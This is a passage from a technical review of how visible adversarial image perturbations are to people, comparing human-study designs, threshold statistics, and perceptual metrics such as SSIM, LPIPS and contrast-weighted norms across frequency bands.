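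Forced choice largely avoids the problem. The observer sees the original, then two candidates, and must say which one has changed. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so an observer who is reliably right more often than that can detect some difference, even if they feel unsure. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers choosing among three options found the perturbed face 60.8% of the time at a budget of 8/255. At 4/255 they found it 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

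Some tests add a "Cannot tell" button. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses one to separate recognition of a badly damaged image from a lucky guess among ten categories. In a detection test, the button would let differences in caution affect the results again, because some people would press it even when their guesses would have been right more often than not.

In an adjustment test, the observer turns up the perturbation and stops when it becomes just noticeable. This gives a threshold in one trial, whereas a forced-choice test may need hundreds of trials. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) covered 30 combinations of image and perturbation this way in about half an hour per person. However, the threshold depends directly on each person's own idea of "just noticeable". People may also get used to a change that grows in small steps,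 or stop early because they expect to see one.

### Timing, checks and the screen

An experimenter should fix how long each image is shown and put a short blank between the images of a pair. Without the blank, the perturbation flickers when the images switch, which makes low-frequency patterns easier to see. *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms* notes that duration, image size and resolution would all be expected to change detection performance. It also notes that such tests show what level of change people can detect but not which cue they used. For example, people might notice a smooth perturbation by a colour tint or a soft edge, and the detection rate would be the same in either case.

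Online studies need further checks. *SCOOTER* requires participants to read five colour-vision plates correctly, then to show that they understand the task. Attention checks during the rating stage let the researchers remove people who answer without paying attention. The protocol also hides its eligibility rules so that people cannot falsely claim to meet them.

The screen matters more in this comparison than in most because a browser that rescales an image blurs fine grain but leaves smooth blotches almost untouched. JPEG compression has much the same effect. Either would make high-frequency perturbations look less visible than they are, so the files should be lossless and each image pixel should fill exactly one screen pixel. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every image to 256 by 256 pixels by turning each original pixel into a flat square. This gives all participants the same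 magnification, but the sharp edges of the squares add frequencies that the original image did not contain.

Viewing distance is harder to control online, and it changes which frequencies are easier to see. Unknown distances therefore add scatter to the results, and the average may also mix viewers who see the high-frequency pattern more easily with viewers who see the low-frequency one more easily. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) avoided some of this by testing everyone in the same room on one 27-inch monitor, after a round of practice images.

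### Giving every band the same norm

To isolate frequency, the experimenter has to scale the perturbations so that their norms match in the images that people actually see. Two steps can spoil the match:

- Clipping. Adding a perturbation to very dark or very bright pixels pushes some past the ends of the range, and cutting them off changes both the norm and the frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, avoided this by reducing their photographs to 20% of their original contrast before adding noise.
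- Rounding. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels. Rounding adds an error of typically 0.29 levels, which is about 2% of the energy of a perturbation with a typical change of 2 levels and 8% at 1 level. A smooth perturbation of 2 levels also turns into a few flat steps, whose edges people may notice before the blotch itself.

Low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations usually can't match in both L2 and L-infinity norm. At equal L2 norm, fine random noise tends to have a higher peak than coarse noise because it has more independent values, and so more chances of an extreme one. A full comparison needs one set of images whose perturbations have equal L2 norms and another whose perturbations have equal L-infinity norms.

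### Fitting a threshold, and how many trials it takes

A forced-choice test gives a percentage correct at each of several strengths. The threshold comes from a curve through those points. For two alternatives, a common choice is a Weibull function, which we can write as

P(x) = 1 − ½ × 2^(−(x/t)^β).

P is the probability of a correct answer, x is the strength of the perturbation, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The threshold t is the strength at which P is 75%. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* also defines its thresholds at 75% correct on a Weibull curve. A maximum-likelihood fit picks the values of t and β that make the observed answers most probable. *Resolution limit of the eye* (2024) reports such a fit for each observer, from two-interval trials.

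Suppose an observer's true rate at some perturbation strength is 75% and we want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. After N independent trials, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/N). Setting this to 0.05 gives N = 288. With ten trials, the margin would be 27 points.

We usually want the threshold, so we have to convert the error in P to an error in t. Near the threshold, a small proportional change in x changes P by 0.173 × β times that proportion. An error of 0.05 in P therefore corresponds to an error in t of about 10% if β is 3, and about 15% if β is 2. This assumes that every trial is at the threshold and that we already know β. A real test spreads its trials over several strengths, so 300 trials per condition is closer to a minimum. The ratio between two bands then has a margin of about 14%, which is good enough here because the two sets of constants for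 the threshold formula give results for slow and fine ripples at 60 cm that differ by a factor of more than six.

The formula for the margin also assumes independent answers. Three thousand answers from ten people give a less precise estimate than three thousand answers from different people, because one person's eyesight and caution affect all of their answers. Using one photograph repeatedly also reduces precision.

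The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a perturbation is invisible, because a small test can miss a real difference. *SCOOTER* instead sets a tolerance in advance. An attack counts as imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified its images look is within 0.2 of their average rating for real images. With 346 participants, three attacks that change colours and three that use image-generating diffusion models all failed to meet this standard.

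### Thresholds for ten kinds of change

Sen and colleagues tested whether any pixel norm matches what people notice. They perturbed three 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, in ten directions each. Two directions came from attacks on the image classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves the pixel values up or down by equal amounts in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The other eight directions moved values towards mid-grey: one red value at the centre, one at a random place, 288 red values at random pixels, 288 around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 random pixels, an 8 by 12 rectangle, a 101 by 101 square, and the whole image.

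Each trial began with the original image. The right arrow key strengthened the change by one step and the left key weakened it. Participants submitted the image when they thought it had become just noticeably different, and could give up if they saw no difference at 128 grey levels. Many gave up when only one value changed. Participants had to remember the original, though they could step back to it.

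The analysis kept 42 of the 68 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It excluded anyone who submitted outside steps 18 to 22 in any of four guard trials, in which a picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. Sen and colleagues suspect that automatic key repeat caused some of the spread around step 20. If so, the rule also removed people who saw the change but held a key too long.

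The table gives median thresholds, including some that we can work out from the norms the study reports.

| Change | Photograph | Typical change per altered value, in grey levels | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 red values, random | Cat | 62 | 1,052 |
| 288 red values, random | Panda | 57.5 | 976 |
| 288 red values, around the eyes | Cat | 37 | 628 |
| 96 random pixels, all colours | Panda | 31 | 526 |
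| 8 by 12 rectangle | Cat | 35 | 594 |
| 101 by 101 square | Cat | 12 | 2,099 |
| 101 by 101 square | Panda | 6 | 1,050 |
| Whole image towards mid-grey | Panda | 9.5 | 4,920 |
| Whole image towards mid-grey | Macaw | 8.5 | 4,402 |
| FGSM | Panda | 4 | about 2,060 |
| PGD | Macaw | 2 | 1,049 |

No norm matches how people judged visibility, since a norm that did would have the same value at every threshold for the same photograph. The clearest counterexample is the two sets of 288 red values on the cat. Changing either set by the same amount gives the same value of every norm, but the threshold was 62 levels for random pixels and only 37 for those around the eyes, where people tend to look.

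Participants noticed the PGD attack in the macaw image at an L2 norm of about 1,049 and the whole-image shift at about 4,402. PGD on an ordinary classifier produces fine, noise-like changes, while the shift raises pixel values across large dark areas and lowers them across large bright areas. The shift has lower frequencies, yet it needed more than four times the norm, or almost 18 times the energy, to be noticed. Lower frequencies are therefore not always more visible at the same norm.

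The panda gives a similar result. Participants noticed FGSM at about 4 levels and the shift at 9.5. This order is the same under every norm, because each perturbation changes nearly every value by the same amount.

However, the shift isn't purely low-frequency. In each colour, it adds to every value below 128 and subtracts from every other value, so its sign flips wherever the photograph crosses mid-grey. At an outline between a dark and a bright area, the flip slightly lowers the contrast of the existing edge, which is probably hard to notice. In a gentle gradient, it creates a sharp line where there was none. For example, a shift of 8 levels changes neighbouring values of 127 and 128 to 135 and 120.

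The shift's high threshold counts against the rule that lower frequencies are always more visible, even though the shift contains these sharp transitions. Under that rule, the smooth part of the shift should be enough to make it visible. The smooth part seems very likely to hold more than 5.7% of the shift's energy (the square of 1,049/4,402), because the change has the same sign across large areas, and any share above 5.7% would give it a larger norm than the whole PGD perturbation. The result doesn't give a threshold for low frequencies, because the pattern follows the photograph so closely and mostly weakens contrast that is already there.

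The procedure could also have favoured one pattern. Each key press added an L2 norm of 127.5 for PGD and 518 for the shift, and both medians come after about eight presses. Participants went to 62 presses for the red dots, so they weren't just stopping at eight, but the unequal steps make the comparison less precise than the four-figure norms suggest. A forced-choice test would avoid this problem.

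The two patches on the cat show how the choice of norm can reverse a conclusion. Participants noticed the small rectangle at 35 grey levels and the large square at 12, so the large square is easier to see at equal L-infinity norm. The L2 thresholds are 594 for the small rectangle and 2,099 for the large square, so the small rectangle is easier to see at equal L2 norm. A study that reports only one of these norms can support either claim about size, depending on which norm it reports, and the same could happen with frequency.

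Visibility doesn't depend on area alone either. On the panda, participants noticed the 101 by 101 square at 6 levels but needed 9.5 levels when the change covered the whole image. Sen and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white fur made the square's boundary stand out. If they are right, a smooth attack that stops abruptly at the edge of a region may be easier to see than one that continues to the edge of the picture.

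### Same or different after one second

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the perceptibility rate, which is the share of pairs that people call different. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for 250 milliseconds and then the other image for a second. One was a photograph from a 100-category subset of ImageNet and the other was its perturbed version, in random order. The study tested seven attacks at three strengths each. These are the rates for the five that don't rely on a perceptual metric:

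| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity limit of 2, 4 or 8 grey levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 limit of 600, 1,200 or 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Limit on changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If we treat those answers as guesses and correct for them by subtracting 4.1% from each rate and dividing by 95.9%, the L-infinity rates become about 3%, 7% and 36%. The three-choice test on faces, corrected for guessing in the same way, gives 2% at 4/255 and 41% at 8/255. The two tests had quite different designs, but in both, most such perturbations went unnoticed at 4/255 and a large minority were visible at 8/255. The faces, attacks and viewing conditions also differed.

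The 7% at the smallest limit may hardly differ from the 4.1%. A study needs about 970 independent answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 answers per setting, but their total of 14,000 across 21 settings averages 667, and these may not be independent because about five concern each pair. It would be safer to say that people rarely notice a change of 2 levels than that 7% do.

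These rates can't easily be carried over to ordinary classifiers, because each attack targeted a model hardened by training on examples of that attack. Hardening changes which perturbations work. Sharma and colleagues found that models hardened this way were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones, and concluded that the defences relied on perturbations being high in frequency. Perturbations that fool a hardened model therefore probably contain less fine grain and more broad patterns than those that fool an ordinary one. Two perturbations with the same limit of 8 levels can thus differ in frequency depending on the model attacked, and people may see one more easily than the other.

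Recolouring had the highest or joint-highest rate at all three strengths. Its limits are in different units from those in the other rows, so its high rates may just mean larger changes. They are therefore not clear evidence that low frequencies are easier to see, even though recolouring probably has a lot of low-frequency energy because it changes whole regions of similar colour together.

### Judging one image at a time

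Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw five versions of ten bird photographs, with L-infinity limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. The 50 images appeared one at a time, and participants said whether each was perturbed. Before starting, they saw a clean image beside a perturbed one at 8/255, and another clean image beside one at 1/255. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations, identified most of those at 4/255 and above, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

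That last rate is much higher than the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues reported at the same limit, even though these participants had no original beside the image. But other features of the survey made detection easier. Participants had just seen what a perturbation looks like, and they saw each bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four images in five were perturbed, so anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would usually be right. That inclination can't explain the whole result, since the same people flagged almost none of the images at 1/255. The survey is good evidence that people who know what to look for can spot many perturbations at 8/255, but it didn't vary frequency separately from strength.

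*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports far lower detection rates at a higher perturbation limit. Its participants labelled 25 perturbed and 25 clean images, and identified 42% of the perturbed ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two.

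These ten people were told that half of the 40 images were perturbed and were asked to pick the 20 most perturbed, but all 40 were perturbed. The four rates therefore had to average 50%, whatever people saw, so they show only how the attacks ranked. The gap between 84% and 30% is still large for perturbations with the same L-infinity limit, and something about their arrangement must account for it. It could be frequency, colour or position.

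### Smooth colour against fine texture

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to comparing low and high frequencies directly, though it measured realism. It presents one attack that recolours parts of a photograph and another that adds texture from a different photograph. The paper describes the colour changes as locally smooth and relatively low in frequency, and the texture changes as primarily high in frequency. Workers saw an attacked and an unattacked image for three seconds and chose the realistic one. A score of 0.5 means that they chose the attacked image half the time, so they couldn't tell which was which. The study had 598 participants, and at least ten judged each pair.

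The study didn't set out to match norms, but some versions of the two attacks happen to have similar L2 norms:

| Attack | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Chosen as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth recolouring | 0.059 | 0.425 | 47.6% |
| Texture, stronger setting | 0.056 | 0.237 | 41.2% |
| Texture, more rounds | 0.061 | 0.258 | 42.5% |

A true L2 norm can't be smaller than the L-infinity norm, so these L2 figures must be some kind of average over the pixels. At nearly equal L2 norm, people accepted the smooth perturbation more often, even though its largest single change was much bigger. Sharma and colleagues reported the opposite from looking at their own images.

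We can't read this result as one about frequency, for several reasons. One attack changed mostly colour while the other changed texture, and the recolouring method avoided objects whose colour people know, such as a grey road. The workers judged realism, and a red umbrella recoloured blue still looks real. Their choices also depended on the subject of the image. For one weak attack, they picked the attacked image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% when it showed a photocopier. Those rates make sense only if the two images in a pair usually showed different things, so the workers had no original for comparison. *SCOOTER* includes this study among earlier ones that it says lack statistically significant evidence.

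A smooth change in lighting also did well in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*. Participants gave its images one of the two worst scores, which indicate conspicuous damage, in 34.5% of ratings, significantly less often than for two rival attacks. Again, the comparison was between complete methods, so a difference in strength could explain the result. The two studies suggest that a low-frequency change can escape suspicion when it resembles something that happens in real photographs, which arbitrary coloured blotches do not.

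### The noise that stops recognition

Subramanian and colleagues varied frequency alone at a fixed strength. They converted photographs to greyscale, lowered the contrast and added random noise in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands (the highest frequency in each band is twice the lowest). The noise had the same power in every band, and so the same L2 norm on average. Fourteen people then sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock, with unlimited time. For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%.

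Noise interfered most with people's ability to name objects at around 28 to 56 cycles per image, a range about one octave wide. People could still name the object when the noise was well above or below that range. The 76 neural networks in the study were sensitive to ranges 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people can ignore often made the networks fail.

A mask that keeps the lowest 32 DCT coefficients along each axis stops at 16 cycles per image, below the harmful range. A mask that keeps 128 reaches 64 cycles per image and includes the whole range. At the same L2 norm, the narrower mask should therefore interfere less with recognition. But people can recognise a boat through noise they see clearly, so how well they recognise the content doesn't show whether they would notice the change.

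### The experiment that is missing

A search found no study that varied only a perturbation's frequency, at a fixed norm, and asked people whether they could see it. One may exist in older vision research under another name. Subramanian and colleagues used similar images but did not ask whether people could see the perturbations. *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* did measure visibility, and found that coarse distortions were harder to notice than fine ones and that texture hid them. However, its distortions scramble the structure of the picture, so they have no fixed norm to match, and participants looked at the centre of the screen throughout.

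Such an experiment would not be hard to run. It could use 60 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, half smooth and half textured, with their contrast lowered enough to avoid clipping. The experimenter would add brightness noise in one of three octave-wide bands, centred on 3.5, 14 and 56 cycles per image, and test each band at viewing distances of 30 cm and 120 cm on a calibrated screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre.

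| Centre of band, cycles per image | Cycles per degree at 30 cm | Cycles per degree at 120 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 56 | 4.1 | 16.5 |

In each trial, the observer sees the original and then two candidates, each for one second, separated by 250-millisecond blanks. The observer then picks the candidate that differs from the original. Three hundred trials for each of the six conditions would take about two and a half hours per person, spread over several sessions. Thirty observers should be enough. If the ratio between two bands' thresholds typically varies by a factor of 1.5 from person to person, we can estimate its average to within about 16% with thirty people.

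The threshold for each band is an L2 norm, so the results directly test whether low-frequency noise is easier to see at the same norm. If the lowest band has the lowest threshold at both 30 cm and 120 cm, the claim holds over the usual range of viewing distances. If the order reverses between the two, the claim holds only at some distances. The models of contrast sensitivity make different predictions at 30 cm. The Ahumada–Peterson parabola predicts that the finest band will be by far the easiest to see, whereas the version with a flat threshold at low frequencies predicts nearly equal thresholds. At 120 cm, both predict that the finest band will be harder to see than the middle one.

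The table includes two pairs of conditions that match in cycles per degree but differ in the number of cycles across the picture. If thresholds differ within a pair, cycles per degree alone can't predict visibility, and a model must also include the size of the pattern.

A second round should replace the noise with real attacks. Attack perturbations follow the objects in a photograph more closely than noise does, which may hide them or draw attention to them, and only a test with the finished images can show which. The same attack would run on the same classifier under low-frequency masks of 32 and 128 coefficients, and under a high-frequency mask that keeps as many coefficients as the 128 mask. Half of the observers would see perturbations with equal L2 norms, and the other half would see perturbations with equal L-infinity norms. This round should also test colour.

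## Choosing an automatic measure of visibility

Testing one perturbation properly takes hundreds of human answers, and evaluating an attack can involve thousands of images. Instead of using human observers, researchers usually compute a number from the original and changed images. For perturbations confined to one frequency band, this works only if the number varies with frequency roughly as human sensitivity does, which is not true of most common measures.

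To compare a measure with human vision, we can find how strong a ripple must be at each frequency for the measure to reach a fixed value. These strengths give a sensitivity curve for the measure, which we can plot beside the human one.

### Pixel norms and the disturbance visibility index

Pixel norms ignore both the arrangement of the changes and the viewing distance, so their sensitivity curves for ripples are almost flat.

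The position of the distortion also matters to people, apart from its frequency. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) collected 39,680 scores from 775 people for pairs of clean and perturbed faces. They judged that universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to every image, barely reduced quality. They gave lower scores to perturbations computed for each image, which concentrated the distortion in small areas. The paper concludes that root-mean-square error, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, doesn't reflect this kind of damage.

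Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, proposed a correction for the same problem. Their normalised disturbance visibility index (NDV) is

NDV = 1,000 × ‖δ‖₂ / (‖δ‖₀ + ε),

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of values that changed and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Although the paper is about frequency, the index has no frequency term. When a perturbation changes nearly every value, the denominator is just the size of the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the index is then the L2 norm divided by about 150. Most of the ImageNet results in the paper follow this pattern. For example, an attack with an L2 norm of 13.98 has an index of 0.092. The index therefore ranks dense perturbations, including most low-frequency ones, exactly as L2 does.

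For sparser perturbations, NDV can be worse than L2. The small rectangle and the large square were by definition equally noticeable at the thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured on the cat photograph, but their L2 norms differ by a factor of 3.5 and their NDV values by a factor of 30.

An attacker can also lower the index by changing more of the image. Square Attack, which adds coarse coloured squares, has an average L2 norm of 13.66 and an NDV of 0.153 in the paper's tests, which implies that it changes about 59% of the values. If it also changed every remaining value by one grey level, the index would fall to about 0.091, but the squares would be just as visible. Zhang and colleagues support the index with three examples in which Square Attack looks more conspicuous than their own attack at nearly the same L2 norm, but these are too few to establish that the index follows human judgement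 in general.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. For a window with mean values μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)].

C₁ and C₂ prevent division by nearly zero. Their usual values are 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

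The μ terms compare brightness and the σ terms compare the pattern inside the window. A ripple much wider than the window mostly shifts the mean, which barely affects the score unless the shift is large. A ripple that fits inside the window changes the variance, which affects the score strongly. SSIM therefore acts as a filter that lets slow changes through, and its cut-off is in pixels. With the 7 by 7 window that Sen and colleagues used, we can calculate how strong a ripple must be to bring the score down to 0.95 on a flat mid-grey image 299 pixels wide:

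| Ripple | Share of its energy inside a window | Peak change for SSIM of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle across the image | 0.2% | 40 grey levels |
| 19 pixels per cycle (edge of the n = 32 mask) | 38% | 4 |
| 4.7 pixels per cycle (edge of the n = 128 mask) | 95% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 pixels per cycle (edge of the n = 256 mask) | Nearly 100% | 2.5 |

Human thresholds look quite different. McCann and Hall's observers could see a single broad cycle at a contrast equivalent to about 9 grey levels, which gives an SSIM of about 0.998 here. SSIM also remains fully sensitive to the finest ripples, while a person at 120 cm needs many times the minimum visible contrast to see them.

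Tests by Zhang and colleagues show the same bias on real attacks. On one classifier, Boundary Attack had an L2 norm of 13.98 and an SSIM of 0.78. GeoDA, which normally searches among low-frequency DCT patterns, had a larger L2 norm, 32.99, but a better SSIM, 0.87. We don't know which perturbation people would notice more easily, but an evaluation that relied on SSIM would favour GeoDA's smoother one for reasons that have little to do with human vision.

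SSIM allows for texture. In a window with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, a fine ripple must peak at about 18 levels to lower the score to 0.95, compared with 2.5 on flat grey. But the formula uses only the total variance, so broad shading and fine grain of equal variance reduce the ripple's effect on the score equally. Versions that first convert the images to greyscale also miss any colour change that leaves the grey value unchanged. This is a serious weakness for low-frequency perturbations, which often show up as tints.

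### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the two images after a neural network has processed them. The network is an ordinary image classifier, often AlexNet, an early one from 2012. At each layer and each position, it produces a list of numbers, one for each pattern that the layer has learned to detect. LPIPS scales every list to length 1 and measures how far the lists for the two images differ. If ĝₗ(x) holds the scaled lists at layer l, which has width wₗ and height hₗ, then

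φ(x) = (ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L)),

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this version. The original 2018 version also multiplies the scaled lists by weights fitted to human judgements.

The formula does not include frequency. Early layers respond mostly to edges and fine texture and later ones to larger arrangements, so the measure's sensitivity to each frequency depends on the network, its training and the size of the image in pixels. No one set this sensitivity to match the eye's, and it can be found only by measurement. Scaling the lists to length 1 probably creates a crude form of masking, because a faint pattern can change the direction of a weak response in a flat area more easily than that of a strong response in a textured one.

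LPIPS has no input for viewing distance. We can partly account for distance, in LPIPS or SSIM, by first resizing both images to a fixed number of pixels per degree of visual angle. For a viewer twice as far away, this means halving the image's width and height, which removes the finest ripples much as the eye's optics do. Resizing doesn't reproduce the eye's reduced sensitivity to very low frequencies, and the network in LPIPS may give odd results for images far from the size it was trained on.

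### Norms weighted by contrast sensitivity

The remaining option is to build human thresholds into the norm. Let Vₖ be a DCT coefficient of the perturbation and Tₖ the threshold for that frequency, from a formula such as Ahumada and Peterson's. A weighted norm is then

E = (Σ |Vₖ/Tₖ|^β)^(1/β).

A value of 1 means the model predicts a just-noticeable change. The exponent β determines how visible many weak components are in combination. With β = 2, the measure is an L2 norm with a different weight for each frequency. But Ahumada and colleagues' rule that thresholds fall with the fourth root of the number of blocks implies β = 4. The choice matters for perturbations that fill the image. If the same pattern appears in 1,400 blocks at one-sixth of its threshold, E is about 6 with β = 2, which suggests an obvious change, and about 1 with β = 4.

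This measure needs much more information than the others:

| Measure | What determines its response to frequency | Viewing information |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel norms | Nothing | None |
| NDV | Nothing | None |
| SSIM | The window's width in pixels | None, unless we resize the images |
| LPIPS | The network and its training | None, unless we resize the images |
| Weighted norm | Measured human thresholds | Pixels per degree, screen luminance and the screen's response to grey levels |

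The accuracy of a weighted norm depends on its thresholds, which are least certain at low frequencies. Deng and Karam held each band to the limits from their threshold matrix, which should have made the bands about equally hard to see. After looking at the images, they still judged people to be more sensitive to the low-frequency part. Thresholds for isolated blocks tend to underestimate how visible low frequencies are.

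### Two human studies that seem to disagree

Sen and colleagues concluded that pixel norms, SSIM and the distance between network features all fail to match what people notice. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people called images different. Both conclusions can hold because the studies tested different features, perturbations and kinds of agreement.

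Sen and colleagues measured distance using the 2,048 features in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the same network their two adversarial attacks targeted. An attack on a classifier works by changing those features until the label changes, so the distance is bound to be large whether or not people can see the perturbation. On the macaw photograph, the median feature distance at the human threshold was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for randomly placed red dots. Laidlaw and colleagues combined several layers of AlexNet, including early ones whose features are closer to the pixels, and their attacks on other classifiers did not target AlexNet.

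The perturbations also differed. Sen and colleagues' set ranged from one altered value to all 268,203, which is a hard test for any single formula. If a perturbation changes s values by an equal amount a, its p-norm is a × s^(1/p), so we can calculate the p at which two perturbations have equal norms at their thresholds. For the rectangle and the square on the cat, it is 4.4. On the panda, it is 2.8 for the random coloured dots and the square, and 5.8 for the dots and the whole-image shift. No positive p gives the square and the shift equal norms, because people needed a stronger change to notice the shift even though it covered more of the image.

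The 3-norm was the least bad of the measures in that study, as those exponents would suggest, but the scoring method makes the ranking less reliable than it looks. Sen and colleagues divided each threshold value by the measure's distance between the original photograph and a black image, then compared standard deviations. If one measure gave thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 on this scale and another gave 0.10 and 0.12, the first pair would differ tenfold and the second by only 20%, yet the first measure would rank higher because its standard deviation is smaller. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean would have been fairer. This problem doesn't affect the rejection of the individual measures, which rests on separate statistical tests.

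The kind of agreement matters most when choosing a metric. Sen and colleagues tested whether a measure has the same value at each threshold on the same photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged LPIPS over all the image pairs for one attack at one strength and compared that average with the average human response. Each of their 21 settings had about 133 pairs, so averaging would shrink the errors on single images by a factor of more than 11 if those errors were independent. A measure can therefore be badly wrong about many individual photographs and still reach 0.94.

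With 21 points, a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 0.98, and the true uncertainty is larger because the three points from each attack are related. Testing each attack at three strengths also raises the correlation for any measure that increases with strength. This can't fully explain the high correlation, because L2 also increases with strength but fitted less well than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

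Other datasets can also make a measure look better than it is by including a wide range of perturbation strengths. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected human ratings for six attacks, with settings chosen to produce changes ranging from imperceptible to heavy impairment. Almost any measure will separate the two ends of that scale. To judge whether a perturbation is visible, we need to know how well a measure performs near the threshold of visibility.

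LPIPS is therefore reasonable for ranking quite different kinds of attack on average, but there is no good evidence for using a fixed LPIPS value as the limit of visibility in a single image. Neither study varied frequency while holding the norm constant, so we can't tell from the 0.94 whether LPIPS ranks smooth and fine perturbations correctly.

### Fooling the measure

A neural metric is built from a classifier, so it inherits the classifier's weakness to small, deliberate changes. It may give a large distance for a change that people can't see, as happened with the Inception V3 features. It may also give a small distance for a visible change, which is more useful to an attacker.

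An attack that uses the metric as its limit will look for the second kind of failure, even if nobody intended that. The mathematics of one such attack by Laidlaw and colleagues shows why. At each step, it looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error while moving the metric's features by no more than a set amount. If g is the gradient of the classifier's error and J is the matrix that converts small pixel changes into feature changes, the best step points along

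(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

If two patterns affect the features independently and help the attack equally, but the features respond half as strongly to one of them, the formula gives that pattern four times the amplitude. This suits the attacker if the eye is also less sensitive to that pattern. But if the eye sees both equally well, the extra amplitude goes into a pattern whose visibility the metric underestimates. SSIM would have the same problem. It responds least to gradual shifts in brightness, so an attack tuned on it would tend to favour low frequencies.

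After such optimisation, a good score mainly shows that the optimiser worked, so the attack's visibility needs to be checked by a method that was not used to make it. LPIPS with a different network is better than nothing, but two networks trained on the same photographs may underestimate the visibility of the same patterns. A measure built on other principles is a stronger check, and human judgement is the strongest. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people images from their LPIPS-limited attacks and found that these attacks were the most powerful at a given rate of human detection, so LPIPS was still somewhat useful as a limit at the strengths they tested.

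### What recent papers report

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, present an attack that blends the outputs of ten existing ones. It learns the blend by minimising

1.3 × (confidence in the correct label) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM),

and the paper then assesses human imperceptibility with SSIM, LPIPS and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Against one hardened classifier, DASH scored 94.43 on SSIM, scaled to 100, compared with 83.18 for the rival attack AdvAD. Since DASH trained on SSIM, that gap is weak evidence that people would notice it less. The improvement of about 0.015 in LPIPS is more independent, but the number has no agreed meaning in terms of visibility. FID compares the feature statistics of two whole collections of images, so it can't show whether anyone would notice a difference within a pair.

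In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat limited the largest single change in attacks that already had an L1 budget. They chose each limit using attack success alone and computed perceptual distances afterwards. On ImageNet, a limit of 4/255 reduced one attack's median LPIPS by 68.2% and its median DISTS, another learned distance that compares structure and texture, by 61.6%. The authors caution that these reductions show lower measured distortion but do not establish a visibility threshold or show that people cannot see the perturbations.

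A plain norm such as L2 might have shown much the same thing as LPIPS. In a related comparison at equal L1 norm, the limit raised the effective number of altered values from about 215 to 1,770. That number is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, so the increase implies an L2 norm about 65% lower, close to the fall in LPIPS. The medians come from different runs, and the match may be partly coincidence. Still, reporting L2 beside LPIPS would let readers see how much LPIPS adds.

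*IFAP* (Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda, IEEE Access, December 2025) introduces Frequency Cosine Similarity, which measures how closely the shape of a perturbation's spectrum matches that of the photograph. The paper also presents a method called input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP). According to Doshisha University's press release *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method reshapes a perturbation in the DCT domain so that its spectrum follows the photograph's. IFAP scored higher than earlier methods on structural and textural similarity, and its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better. Okuda expects criteria based on human perception and frequency to become more common over the next five to ten years.

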